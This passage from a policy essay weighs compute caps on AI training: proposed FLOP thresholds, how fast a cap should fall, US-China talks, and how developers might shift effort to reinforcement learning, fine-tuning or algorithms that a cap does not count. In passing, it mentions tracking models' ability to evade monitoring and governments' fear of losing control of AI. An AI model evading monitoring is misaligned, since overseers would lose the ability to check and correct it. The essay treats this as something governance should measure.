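The proposed limits vary widely. Koopmanschap and Barten list bans that begin at 10^24 FLOP in MIRI's draft, 10^25 in the plan by Al Ramiah and colleagues, and 10^27 in two other plans. This thousandfold range is equivalent to almost four years of efficiency gains at sixfold a year. Scholefield and colleagues found a similar spread in proposed thresholds for international regulation, from 10^21 to 10^25 FLOP. The disagreement is partly about how dangerous models of a given size are and partly about what the limit should achieve.

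How quickly the cap should fall depends on its purpose. To prevent superintelligence, as MIRI's draft aims to do, governments would hold effective compute constant, so if efficiency rose sixfold a year, the cap would fall to a sixth of its level each year. To give workers time to adapt, they might let effective compute rise by 50% a year, and the cap would fall only to a quarter. After three years, the second cap would be about 3.4 times as high as the first. If governments mainly wanted to reduce electricity use, they would do better to limit data centres' total consumption than the size of each training run.

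All these concerns have supporters. *How could the US and China verifiably slow AI?* (josefely, 2026) cites a poll in which 64% of Americans said AI was developing too fast, and lists reasons including carbon emissions, unemployment, cyberattacks and the concentration of political power.

The United States and China have so far agreed on much less, and neither of the agreements below limits training. In September 2026 they agreed to discuss AI's risks and benefits and to set up a communication channel, according to the Reuters report in Slashdot's *China and the US Say They've Agreed to Start Talks About AI* (2026). In November their presidents agreed that people should be involved in major military decisions that use AI, but *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) notes that neither side explained how this would work.

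This lack of a common purpose makes it hard to delegate the cap to experts, who would have to choose the goal as well as the means. Governments may find it easier to agree on a schedule, because they can accept the same numbers for different reasons. Cass Sunstein called such bargains "incompletely theorized agreements" in 1995. They are most vulnerable when circumstances change. If researchers learned to monitor powerful models reliably, a government that had feared losing control of AI would want to raise the cap, while one that had wanted to protect jobs would see no reason to.

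### Progress that a training cap doesn't count

AI developers could shift their effort to whatever a training cap doesn't cover, just as British banks moved business elsewhere to avoid a penalty on growing deposits.

When the EU drafted its AI Act, pretraining accounted for 90–99% of training compute, according to Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute based AI policies*. Developers now rely much more on other methods, including synthetic data, training on another model's output, and reinforcement learning. Regulators often don't count the compute these methods use. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* finds that the best models' scores began rising almost twice as fast in April 2024. This acceleration roughly coincided with the rise of reasoning models and greater use of reinforcement learning.

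MIRI's draft covers some of this by counting reinforcement learning and fine-tuning as training, and by forbidding anyone from training an existing model further with more than 10^23 FLOP. But *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) reports that fine-tuning usually takes less than 1% of the compute used for pretraining. For DeepSeek-R1, 1% of its training compute would be about 4 × 10^22 FLOP. A run of that size would be legal with inspectors' approval, and one a quarter as large would need no approval.

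No training cap, however low, can stop developers from letting a model reason for longer. Barnett replies that dangerous amounts of extra reasoning might require large clusters, which governments would already be monitoring.

Companies can also put more effort into better algorithms. Hyperdimensional's *Compute Thresholds are Ineffective* argued in April 2024 that developers already wanted to use less compute because it was expensive, and that legal thresholds gave them another reason. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025) compared past inventions with possible compute limits and concluded that caps alone were unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically. But research has been using more compute over time. If that trend continued, the typical invention in 2028 would need a cluster of about 1,000 H100s, and a strict hardware limit might then slow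 research.

Regulators could count more kinds of activity. According to 凤凰网科技, Kaplan recommends tracking models' capabilities after all their training, their ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI accelerates AI research, alongside pretraining loss. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Dean and Larsen (2026) propose that companies record how they use all their compute. In their example, the share that goes to capabilities research falls from 66% to 20%. A company couldn't evade this limit by moving work from pretraining to reinforcement learning, because both count as capabilities research. Dean and Larsen think thorough audits could keep errors to about 6%, even if companies tried to cheat. A company could still use its 20% to look for better algorithms.

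Central banks gave up money targets when people switched to forms of money the targets didn't cover. They instead adjusted interest rates to control inflation, which spending can raise whatever form of money people use. Governments can't easily switch from capping compute to limiting AI capabilities directly, because capabilities are much harder to measure than inflation.

Substitution favours expert review, because reviewers can start counting a new method when developers adopt it. A schedule that covered only pretraining would have missed most of the gains from reasoning models. The drafters of a schedule could define training broadly from the start, as MIRI did by including any process that optimises a model's internal numbers. Somebody would still have to decide whether each new method fits the definition, and that decision could matter more than a year's cut in the cap.
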